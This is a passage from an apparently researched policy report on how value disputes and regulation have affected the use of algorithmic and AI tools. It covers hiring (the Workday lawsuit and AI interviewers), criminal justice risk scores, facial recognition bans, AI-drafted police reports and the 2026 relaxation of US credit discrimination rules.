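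More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to split their claims into individual cases and to refuse nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of these people. The applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Their expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

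These are one side's arguments. The 112 employers make up about 18% of the roughly 600 in Workday's comparison, far below the survey figures of 73% or more for AI in hiring. Some of the other 500 may use another vendor's tools, and those that left the features off may have feared a lawsuit, doubted the tools or never looked at the settings. Even so, the gap is a reason not to count every company that owns AI software as one that uses it.

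Much of the dispute in court is factual, since better data could show whether the software rates older applicants lower. Part of it concerns the law's purpose. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports, and two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way. The age claim is still pending before Lin. More than three years after Mobley sued, she has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate, and her orders so far have not required anyone to stop using them.

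Federal regulators have put little pressure on employers. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's suit against Workday, but it later deleted the AI guidance that the brief had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that by early 2026 the agency had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI. In 2023 the EEOC settled with a company whose software had automatically rejected all older applicants, but software can do that with a simple age rule and no AI.

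### Tools that companies withdrew

The best-known abandoned hiring tool belonged to Amazon. Reuters reported in 2018 that a team there began building models in 2014 to rate job applicants, using résumés from the previous ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in a club's name, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected those two faults but could not be sure there were no others. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

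The Amazon case involved no apparent disagreement about values, though people often cite it as a story about fairness. Nobody is known to have argued that Amazon should mark down graduates of women's colleges. Even a company indifferent to equality would have had reason to drop a tool that recommended the wrong people.

HireVue's case is more mixed. Its software used to analyse applicants' faces in recorded interviews as well as what they said. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. It said that visual analysis added little to predictions based on people's words, and its chief executive told Wired that the feature wasn't worth the concern it caused. Some critics thought that a face reveals nothing about how well someone will work, which is a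 factual claim. Others would have objected even if faces did reveal something. HireVue could satisfy both groups with little loss of accuracy, and it went on scoring what applicants said.

| Case | What the company did | Main cause | Would agreement about values have saved the tool? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Abandoned the model | Bad data and poor recommendations | No |
| HireVue | Dropped facial analysis, kept the rest | Public objections to a feature of little use | Possibly |
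| Employer in Wright and colleagues' study | Stopped using its tools for New York jobs | The cost or risk of complying with the law | Possibly |

### When AI conducts the interview

*AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey in which most HR leaders said they would trust AI to interview candidates, a larger role in hiring than sorting résumés. Two large experiments suggest that this trust is justified.

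*Voice AI in Firms*, by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

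The last two figures cover all applicants, not just those hired. They are almost equal, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last the month as those hired after a human interview. The gain came from finding more suitable people in the same pool.

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Those interviewed by AI were also about half as likely to report sex discrimination. One reason these results differ from the polls is that the AI only asked the questions, and a person made the decision. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) similarly reports that job seekers would accept AI interviews if there were human review and clear rules, based on a survey of 2,832 people by the hiring software company Greenhouse. Convenience may matter as well, since an AI interviewer is available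 at any hour. People seeking call-centre work in the Philippines may also feel differently from the Americans and Britons who answered the polls.

The second experiment, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), involved about 37,000 applicants for a junior software developer job. Some went through ordinary résumé screening and others through an AI interview. Human interviewers, who didn't know how each candidate had been screened, then passed 53% of those who got through the AI interview and 29% of those who got through résumé screening. The experiment measured the interviewers' opinions of the candidates, not how well anyone did the job. One of the researchers runs the company that sells the AI interviewer.

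The experiments show that AI can improve hiring while a person still makes the decision, so employers can get that improvement without first winning an argument about automated decisions. Neither experiment settles how applicants over 40 fare, which is the question in Mobley's case.

### Why employers did not wait as lenders did

American employers generally need nobody's approval to use an AI hiring tool, whereas banks have to validate a model before using it. A Workday customer can turn Candidate Skills Match on or off in the software it already has, so people who might object may never hear of the decision. The EU has postponed its checks on hiring tools. Most employers also rent these tools, so they have little reason to wait for clearer law.

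Disputes that stop a project usually begin when someone notices harm, and rejected job applicants know less than refused borrowers about why they were turned down. A lender must give reasons, while an employer can usually send a form letter or nothing. Mobley's fellow plaintiffs could not tell from their rejections which employers had used the software, and the students in New York could seldom find out even with half an hour to search.

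The same obscurity makes it hard to detect tools that don't work. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and may have no good measure of how the people it hired perform. So a tool can stay in use and spread before anyone has settled whether it is accurate or fair.

Small employers are also hard to hold to any statistical standard, because chance could easily explain a gap between groups among a few dozen applicants. Most would have to wait years to get enough applicants to show whether their software is biased.

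The vendors do have enough data, and they supply the same system to many firms. New York City's law nevertheless places its duties on employers, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers can then assume that the vendor has dealt with fairness, while vendors say that the employer makes the decision. Connecticut has tried to fix the employers' side of this problem. Since October 2026, employers there may not use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

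Firms could adopt these tools without each debating them because they bought them from vendors, but this also means that a single ruling, such as one in Mobley's case, could slow their use across many firms. An employer that loses a discrimination suit changes its own practice, while a vendor that loses one may have to change a product for thousands of customers at once.

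## Have disputes over risk scores slowed AI in criminal justice?

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that scores how likely a defendant or offender is to miss court or be arrested again. A state often has to pass a law and hold hearings before judges can use one, whereas an employer can start using a hiring tool without telling anyone. Pennsylvania took ten years to introduce an instrument for sentencing. This is probably the clearest American case of a dispute over values delaying a working formula, but the dispute explains only part of the ten years, and judges have barely used the instrument.

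### Pennsylvania's ten years

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature told its Commission on Sentencing, which writes guidelines for judges, to adopt a formula for estimating an offender's risk of committing another crime. The prison population was rising, and legislators hoped to find people who could safely serve a sentence outside prison, according to the public radio station WITF (2019). The Commission then published five drafts.

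| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | The legislature orders a formula |
| April 2015 | First draft, three hearings |
| April 2017 | Second draft, five hearings |
| April 2018 | Third draft, three hearings |
| November 2018 | Fourth draft, five hearings |
| July 2019 | Fifth draft, three hearings |
| September 2019 | The Commission adopts a formula by 7 votes to 2 |
| July 2020 | Courts begin using it |

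The delay can't have been due to computing, because a clerk could work out the score on paper. The formula adds up points for seven facts, including age, sex and the number of previous convictions. An offender under 21 gets five points for age and one over 49 gets none, and totals run from 0 to 18. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists a 2012 report on developing the scale and a 2013 report on validating it, so it had a version of the formula about seven years before any judge used one.

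Public opposition cannot explain the whole delay either. The Commission spent more than four years studying reoffending and testing scales before it published anything the public could oppose. The dispute over the drafts accounts for at most the five years after April 2015, and six months of that time was spent training judges.

### What the opponents objected to

By December 2018, opponents of Pennsylvania's sentencing algorithm included the Philadelphia District Attorney's Office, the city's public defenders and bar association, and the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. officials spent 8 years developing an algorithm for sentencing*. A member of the Legislative Black Caucus planned a bill to repeal the 2010 order to develop it. The Commission's director, Mark Bergstrom, thought much of the opposition came from poor communication,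 since he and his critics both wanted more individual sentences and more alternatives to prison.

He had a point about some of the objections. The defenders feared that judges would give longer sentences to people labelled high risk, which an experiment could test. They also complained that the high-risk label was right only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. In its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing answered with these counts.

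| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 11,947 | 3,507 | 15,454 |
| Did not reoffend | 10,967 | 19,431 | 30,398 |
| All offenders | 22,914 | 22,938 | 45,852 |

The defenders divided the 11,947 people who were rated high risk and reoffended by all 22,914 rated high risk, and got 52%. The Commission divided the same number by all 15,454 who reoffended, and got 77%. As with COMPAS, both calculations are right. The comparison with a coin flip is unfair, because only 34% of these people reoffended, so high-risk labels assigned at random would have been right 34% of the time. But the Commission's 77% does not count the 36% of non-reoffenders who were also rated high risk. The counts also split everyone into two halves, whereas the formula puts most people in a middle category.

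Whether 48 wrong labels in 100 are too many depends on what the label leads to. A mistake does little harm if the label leads to drug treatment, but a lot if it leads to another year in prison. The Commission had tried to avoid weighing such mistakes by setting its cut-offs one standard deviation either side of the average score, which rated about 16% of people low risk and 16% high. It called the alternative, choosing cut-offs by comparing the two kinds of error, a political process. Then students at Carnegie Mellon University who had reviewed the formula recommended raising the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12. The Commission objected that this would shrink the high-risk group to under 5%, but adopted the change anyway.

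The Commission made a similar choice about sex. The formula gives men one extra point because 35% of men and 26% of women in the data reoffended. Dropping that point would have raised the share of women rated high risk from 7.9% to 14.0% without changing men's ratings. People who think the state must never score men and women differently would accept that increase, but the Commission kept the point to avoid it.

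Other objections would have applied even to a perfectly accurate formula. In The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, Asli Bashir argues that the state's sentencing law puts retribution first, so a court should punish people for what they did, and a forecast has no bearing on that. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that testified with a centre at New York University's law school, wanted the Commission to show that its formula would reduce racial disparities and the number of people in prison, which an accurate formula might not do.

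### What the Commission gave up

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing responded to critics by reducing what its formula does. *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), the third draft, differs from the final version in almost everything a judge would notice.

| | April 2018 draft | Version in force since July 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it predicts | A new arrest, or a return to prison for breaking release terms | A new arrest that ends in a conviction |
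| Number of scales | Ten | One |
| What the judge sees | A summary with the score and the risk category | The note "Additional Information Recommended" |
| Share of offenders flagged | About 32% | About 22% (18% low risk, 4% high risk) |
| What the judge must consider | The summary | The additional information, if anyone provides it |

A low-risk burglar and a high-risk burglar now get the same note, and the judge cannot tell from the form which is which. An earlier version of the formula also counted the offender's county. The Commission dropped that factor because many Black Pennsylvanians live in the heavily policed counties around Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. After the last hearings, it also abandoned a plan for county probation officers to do a second, more detailed risk assessment of everyone the formula flagged. The ACLU of Pennsylvania told its members that they had won these changes,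 but it continued to oppose the formula.

Some of the opposition was about work and money. Probation officers called the scheme an unnecessary burden. The Commission estimated that the July 2019 version would require about 9,750 assessments a year, an 11% increase for counties that already did them. It asked the public whether it should wait for funding, but went ahead without it.

### What judges did with it

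For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about whether they used the formula at all. Two looked at the note regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five called the formula useless or worthless. One judge, when told that the county was using it, telephoned a supervising judge to check.

Pruss had campaigned against this kind of technology, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk. But judges who agree to an interview about risk scores probably know more about them than most. The Commission's own first analysis, in 2021, also supports her findings, since it found no effect on sentences.

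About half the judges said that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias, but for most of them these were secondary reasons for not using it. The note suggests that the judge order a pre-sentence report, and judges already had settled habits about this. Some always ordered one, others almost never did, and nearly half thought they learned little from the reports that the defendant couldn't tell them. Training had coincided with the start of the pandemic. Several judges who ignored the formula liked other risk scores, and one wanted the form to state whether a person was high, moderate or low risk, a label the critics had persuaded the Commission to remove.

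So the dispute both delayed the formula and removed most of what a judge might have used. Pennsylvania ended up with a risk score that counts as deployed but has almost no influence on sentences. The 2018 draft probably would not have influenced them much more, given how judges elsewhere have treated scores they can see.

Pennsylvania's rules require its Commission on Sentencing to revalidate the formula every three years, and the Commission's *Reports and Publications* page lists a revalidation. The threatened repeal has not happened, since the 2026 text of Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still includes the 2010 order.

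Two other risk scores in Pennsylvania's justice system seem to have drawn much less opposition than the sentencing formula. The state's parole guidelines openly sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk using a 54-point questionnaire, according to the Pennsylvania Code and Bulletin. Its juvenile courts use a score to help decide whom to detain before a first hearing, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument Revalidation Study* (2025) found that it predicts failure reasonably well. A third score, for domestic violence cases before trial, has stalled for practical reasons. The Commission recommended one in March 2020 and again in September 2023, but the pandemic interrupted the work, and the Commission says the legislature must first amend a statute.

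### New Jersey, California and the Loomis ruling

Pennsylvania was slower than many other states. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by late 2018 at least 18 had some form of risk assessment at sentencing. New Jersey passed its bail reform in 2014, and courts across the state began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that a private foundation had developed for pretrial release decisions, on 1 January 2017. The number of people awaiting trial in New Jersey's jails fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Some of that fall happened before courts began using the score, and the reform made several other changes at the same time.

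The ACLU's New Jersey branch supported the reform, although the Pennsylvania branch called a similar formula racist. The branches probably disagreed because New Jersey's formula was part of a law that nearly abolished cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. Pennsylvania's was an extra step in sentencing, with no guarantee that it would free anyone. New Jersey's legislators also acted two years before ProPublica's article on COMPAS made risk scores notorious.

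California later tried to make the same change and failed. A 2018 law would have replaced cash bail with risk scores, but bail bond companies, which would have lost their business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law. Human Rights Watch and the California branch of the NAACP also opposed it, because they thought risk scores would be as unfair as cash bail. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so nobody knows how many objected to algorithms, how many wanted to keep cash bail and how many were worried about crime. The vote did not ban risk scores, and counties that already used them could continue.

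The dispute over pretrial scores had set reformers against defenders of the old system, but it came to divide the reformers too. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted the scores for years, withdrew its support in February 2020, saying that the data behind them reflect racial inequality. When campaigners asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to reform bail in Philadelphia, Koepke urged the court not to order a pretrial score as the remedy (*Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania*).

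Courts have mostly allowed the scores to stay in use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man sentenced to six years in prison argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score, since the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge it. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him but held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must warn the judge about its limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling removed a legal doubt about using the scores by limiting their role in sentencing, but it did not settle whether it is fair to sentence anyone with the help of a secret formula.

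### What judges do when they can see the score

Kentucky has required judges to consult a pretrial risk score since 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and even that effect faded as they returned to their old habits. A study by Alex Albright, which Pruss summarises, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases in a way that an audit of the formula alone would have missed.

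These studies compare a court before and after a change, and other things may have changed at the same time. A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised trial in a real court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains the design. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the official at the first hearing saw the PSA's scores and a recommendation. The official could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The trial covered cases from June 2017 to December 2019.

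*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) compares the official's decisions with the recommendations, including in cases where the official did not see the recommendation.

| Share of cases | Not shown the score (943) | Shown the score (948) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official and formula both favour release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Official releases, formula favours cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
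| Official sets cash bail, formula favours release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Officials' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and 76% when they had. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so the score probably changed some decisions, perhaps one in 18. But the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Officials set cash bail in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. Most of the 76% agreement would have happened without the score, so that figure overstates the score's influence.

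In Dane County, seeing the score did not make officials' bail decisions more accurate, and following the formula in every case would have made them less accurate. The case for letting the formula decide would therefore have been weak on accuracy alone, even if nobody had raised a question of values.

That result may not hold everywhere. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) used a court's random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how well judges did when they overrode a pretrial formula. A tenth of the judges did better than the formula would have, but the rest did worse, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. If that is typical, ignoring the score reduces accuracy, and reluctance to follow it matters more than the Dane County figures suggest. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to estimate how judges alone, judges with the score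 and the score alone would perform.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the risk score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers' final report came in January 2024, so the county used the tool for four years without knowing whether it helped. This suggests that courts don't always wait for every doubt to be resolved. Using the score carried little risk for the county, because officials were free to ignore it.

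Risk scores have gained more authority where they can only help the defendant. In Kentucky, court staff can release some low-risk people accused of minor offences without waiting for a judge. Similarly, health insurers may let software approve a treatment but not refuse one.

### Bans on facial recognition

Value disputes stop a technology most directly when a legislature bans it. In 2019 San Francisco banned its agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition, and Boston, New Orleans and several other cities followed in 2020. Some critics pointed to tests in which the software misidentified dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men. Others feared that police could track anyone who walks down a street. Better software could meet the first objection, but it makes the second problem worse.

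Some of the bans did not last. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later it allowed the police to use it for listed purposes if the software was at least 98% accurate across demographic groups in federal tests. That threshold addresses objections about accuracy, but not objections to surveillance itself. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, when violent crime was rising, so that police could search for suspects in serious cases. People in both places still disagreed about surveillance, but the balance of political pressure had changed.

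The bans also prevented less use of facial recognition than they appeared to. In 2024 The Washington Post found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked officers in neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's 2022 rules did not allow that kind of surveillance. These police forces used facial recognition more than the official rules suggested, whereas Pennsylvania's judges use a risk score less than the rules there suggest.

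Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The city kept the technology but agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest people based on a match alone.

### Why public defenders hold back

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and many have far more cases than they can handle, so they have good reason to want help. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 current and former public defence workers for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice*. All had tried AI, but 59% had not used it professionally. The main reasons they gave were cost, office policy, confidentiality and poor output.

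None of the obstacles the defenders described is mainly a disagreement about values. Nobody in the study thought a lawyer was allowed to share a client's secrets, and the defenders wanted AI that runs inside their own office so that no data would leave it. Some prosecutors hand over sensitive evidence only if the defence promises not to put it into an AI system. Nine of the 17 defenders found the output unhelpful or unreliable. One asked a legal research tool about mistrials and got a case in which the mistrial had happened at an earlier trial and was not at issue.

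Participants raised objections based on values when they discussed using AI to talk with clients, argue in court and choose a defence. "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines," one said, and some would keep these tasks for people however good the software became. But such objections were not the main obstacle, because few defenders' offices used AI even for work that nobody wants to reserve for people, such as finding the right ten minutes in 12 hours of video. Sixteen of the 17 participants were eager to use it for reviewing evidence, yet only three said their offices did. Money, confidentiality and quality were holding back this work too.

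The study is small and leaves out lawyers who go ahead and use AI. By April 2026 one tracker had counted 1,345 incidents in which courts identified invented citations, involving 509 lawyers and 16 judges. Courts have responded with more than 100 orders. Some ban AI-written filings, and some only require lawyers to disclose them.

### Police reports written by AI

Police have been quicker than defenders to adopt generative AI. In April 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras American police wear, began selling Draft One. It transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report for the officer to correct and sign. Departments that already used Axon's cameras could often add Draft One without a public debate.

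The first serious resistance came from prosecutors. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It cited an otherwise excellent draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signed such a report would vouch for something false, and a defence lawyer could use the mistake to discredit the rest of the officer's evidence. The prosecutors were worried about errors and losing cases, and they said they might accept better software later.

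Civil liberties groups have objections that better software would not resolve. The ACLU argues that writing a report makes officers account for their use of power, for example by explaining why they thought they had grounds for a search. It also fears that reading an AI draft will influence an officer's memory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later tell which words came from the officer and which from the model. An officer whose report contradicts the video could then blame the software.

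Legislators have responded to this second complaint by requiring disclosure rather than banning the software. Utah passed a law in 2025 requiring police to disclose the use of AI in a report, and from January 2026 California requires them to do this and to keep the first draft. People who disagree about whether software should write the reports could still accept a disclosure rule. Vendors can comply by making a small change to the product, unlike Colorado's insurers, who cannot adapt to a fairness test that does not yet exist.

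The software's main weakness may be that it isn't very useful. Axon sells it as a way to save officers time, but a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers who used it did not finish their reports any faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to buy it because it saved less time than they had hoped.

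## Did deployment speed up when the rules were relaxed?

Nobody can tell yet. Between April and July 2026, American and European authorities relaxed or postponed four sets of rules that apply to AI in consequential decisions. If disputed fairness rules were holding back deployment, institutions should now be putting stalled systems to use. But the most important change, to the US federal rule on credit discrimination, has been in force for only four and a half months, and there seems to be no published survey of whether lenders have changed a model because of it. It is easier to establish how far each change relaxed the rules, and most relaxed them less than they appear to.

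| Rule | What happened | What the authorities removed or postponed | What still applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US rule on credit discrimination | Changed from 21 July 2026 | Liability for unintended gaps between groups | The ban on disparate treatment, the Fair Housing Act and state laws |
| US guidance on banks' models | Replaced on 17 April 2026 | The 2011 guidance, with nothing new for generative AI or agents | Supervisors' power to act against unsafe practices |
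| Colorado's AI Act | Repealed on 14 May 2026 | A duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Ordinary discrimination law and the state's insurance law |
| EU AI Act | Postponed in July 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 or August 2028 | Data protection and equal treatment law |

### What the credit rule changed

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB did so for credit a year later in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. It now states that the Act provides no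 such test. A neutral practice now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm a group.

Suppose a lender's model learns that customers of certain shops default more often, and most of those customers belong to one ethnic group, though nobody picked the shops in order to exclude anyone. Under the old rule, a refused applicant could have challenged the model for its disparate impact, but the CFPB now reads the law as giving the applicant no claim.

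The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that have trouble getting credit. Lenders now have more freedom to ignore gaps between groups but less freedom to close them through these programmes. The CFPB has moved federal credit law towards treating fairness as the absence of disparate treatment rather than of disparate impact.

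The change matters least for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act covers loans secured on a home and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which welcomed the rule, expects its main effects in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business lending. A bank that uses machine learning for both credit cards and mortgages must still defend the mortgage model's effects under federal law, but perhaps not the card model's.

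### Two predictions about what lenders would do

The CFPB argues that the old rule misread ECOA. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to results, but ECOA has no similar wording. The old rule relied instead on committee reports, which Congress never enacted. The CFPB also argues that liability for effects does harm. A lender may drop a policy that would expand credit because it fears a gap between groups, or may weigh race to avoid one, which the law forbids. The CFPB says such liability may also burden developers of AI models that could extend credit to more people. Trade groups added that lenders already have every reason to lend to anyone who will repay, and that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently. A lender that adopts a neutral rule as cover for discrimination would still be breaking the law.

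Consumer advocates answer that Congress meant ECOA to cover the effects of lending practices as well as intent. In its report on the 1976 amendments, a Senate committee said that courts could consider those effects, and named *Griggs* as a guide. In 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act's section on lending does not mention results either, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that the same section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if such claims did not exist. The advocates also argue that intent is hard to prove, especially where software makes the decision. They told the CFPB that it had offered no example of a lender using race to escape liability, and that lenders, unlike employers, can approve one applicant without refusing another. They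 add that testing for gaps helps lenders find good customers they have overlooked.

The legal argument reflects a disagreement about values. When a lender's needless rule turns away someone who would have repaid, and nobody meant any harm, the advocates think the lender has wronged that person, while the CFPB's supporters mostly think it has made a bad business decision. The two sides also disagree about whether removing liability for effects will speed up deployment. The CFPB expects lenders to experiment more with automated underwriting, new modelling techniques and new sources of data. Some of its opponents told it that this liability does not stifle innovation, in which case removing it should lead to very little new experimentation.

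The CFPB estimated that the rule applies to about 494,000 lenders, including some 12,000 banks and other deposit-takers, and that adjusting to it would have a one-off cost of no more than $9,600 each. Neither side had figures for the savings, and the CFPB knew of no data that would support a reliable estimate. It also conceded that other fair lending laws limit the gains.

One consumer group pointed out a tension in the CFPB's reasoning. The CFPB had argued that borrowers would lose little because other laws still restrain lenders, but also that lenders would gain because the rule freed them. The CFPB replied that lenders save on some things, such as examinations, whatever the other laws require. That is a fair answer about paperwork but a weaker one about new models, because a state law that stops a lender from using a model with a wide gap protects the borrower by keeping the model out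 of use.

### The dispute moved to the states

Federal agencies have largely left the field. The FTC ended its own enforcement of disparate impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Several states are moving the other way. In September California's legislators passed a bill to step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, according to Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the federal rule.)

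New Jersey went furthest when its civil rights division adopted a detailed rule in December 2025 on disparate impact in employment, housing, home lending and other fields. State officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block the rule, which it says lets someone challenging a lender rely on census or national figures rather than the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically significant (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

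The association also objects that in housing and home lending the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas the usual three-step test requires the person complaining to prove that one did. A New Jersey lender could hardly prove that no fairer model existed without searching for one itself, which Black and colleagues want lenders everywhere to be required to do. The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability would be to take race into account, and that federal law forbids this. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

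If the association describes the rule correctly, a mortgage lender in New Jersey now faces a stricter standard than it did in 2025. The federal change doesn't help it, because the Fair Housing Act still applies. For other kinds of lenders, the rules vary by state. Consumer Finance Monitor names New Jersey, California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, home to about a quarter of Americans, as states where officials may still pursue lenders over discriminatory effects. A national credit card company can use one model that satisfies the strictest of these states, in which case the federal change makes no difference, or it can pay to build and check a second model for the rest of the country.

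Massachusetts has already shown that a state can act alone. Its settlement with the student lender Earnest came three months after the executive order.

### Waiting for the courts

Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits against the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., arguing among other things that the CFPB did too little to analyze costs and benefits and gave the public only 32 days to comment. The Alliance's lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart's model. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Boston, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

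The Washington suit does not ask the court to suspend the rule, but NCLC thinks the suit could weaken the rule's effect while lenders wait for a decision. The earlier investment example shows why a lender might wait even if it expects the CFPB to win. The system costs 100 and is worth 160 under a permissive rule and 60 under a strict one. Suppose a court will decide within a year, and let c be the chance that the permissive rule survives.

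Invest now: 160c + 60(1 − c) − 100 = 100c − 40

Wait for the ruling: c × 60 / 1.1 ≈ 54.5c

In this example, a lender does better by investing now only if it believes the relaxed rule has more than an 88% chance of surviving in court. At 80%, it would gain 40 on average by going ahead and about 44 by waiting. If each year of waiting also costs it 10 in customers lost to rivals, the threshold falls to 68%. So lenders can keep a project on hold even after a rule is relaxed, for as long as the rule's opponents have a reasonable chance in court.

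A CFPB win in these suits might not settle the question either. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though a later ruling vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed so without deciding. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. So a refused applicant can still sue a lender for disparate impact under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

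### Systems outlast governments

Suppose a lender began work on a new model in July 2026 and needed 18 months to build, test and approve it. If the lender then used the model for five years from January 2028, one of those years would fall under the present administration and four under the next, which takes office in January 2029. The next administration may keep the rule, but the three before this one interpreted the law the opposite way.

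ECOA reduces the risk by giving lenders a defence for what they did in good faith under an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A reversal in 2029 would therefore not expose a lender to ECOA claims over loans it refused in 2028 in reliance on the rule. The reversal could still force the lender to rebuild its model, and the defence does not cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

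Lenders react to expected rule changes as well as actual ones. In August 2026 federal regulators issued guidance forbidding special purpose credit programmes, but Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already closed theirs because they expected it. A bank can close a programme within weeks, whereas building and approving a new scoring model may take a year or more, so we can't conclude much from the quick closures and the apparent absence of new models. Early reactions do complicate any comparison of lending before and after 21 July, however. The executive order had signalled the credit rule 15 months earlier, so lenders who wanted to use the new freedom may have started work in 2025.

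### Permission without clarity

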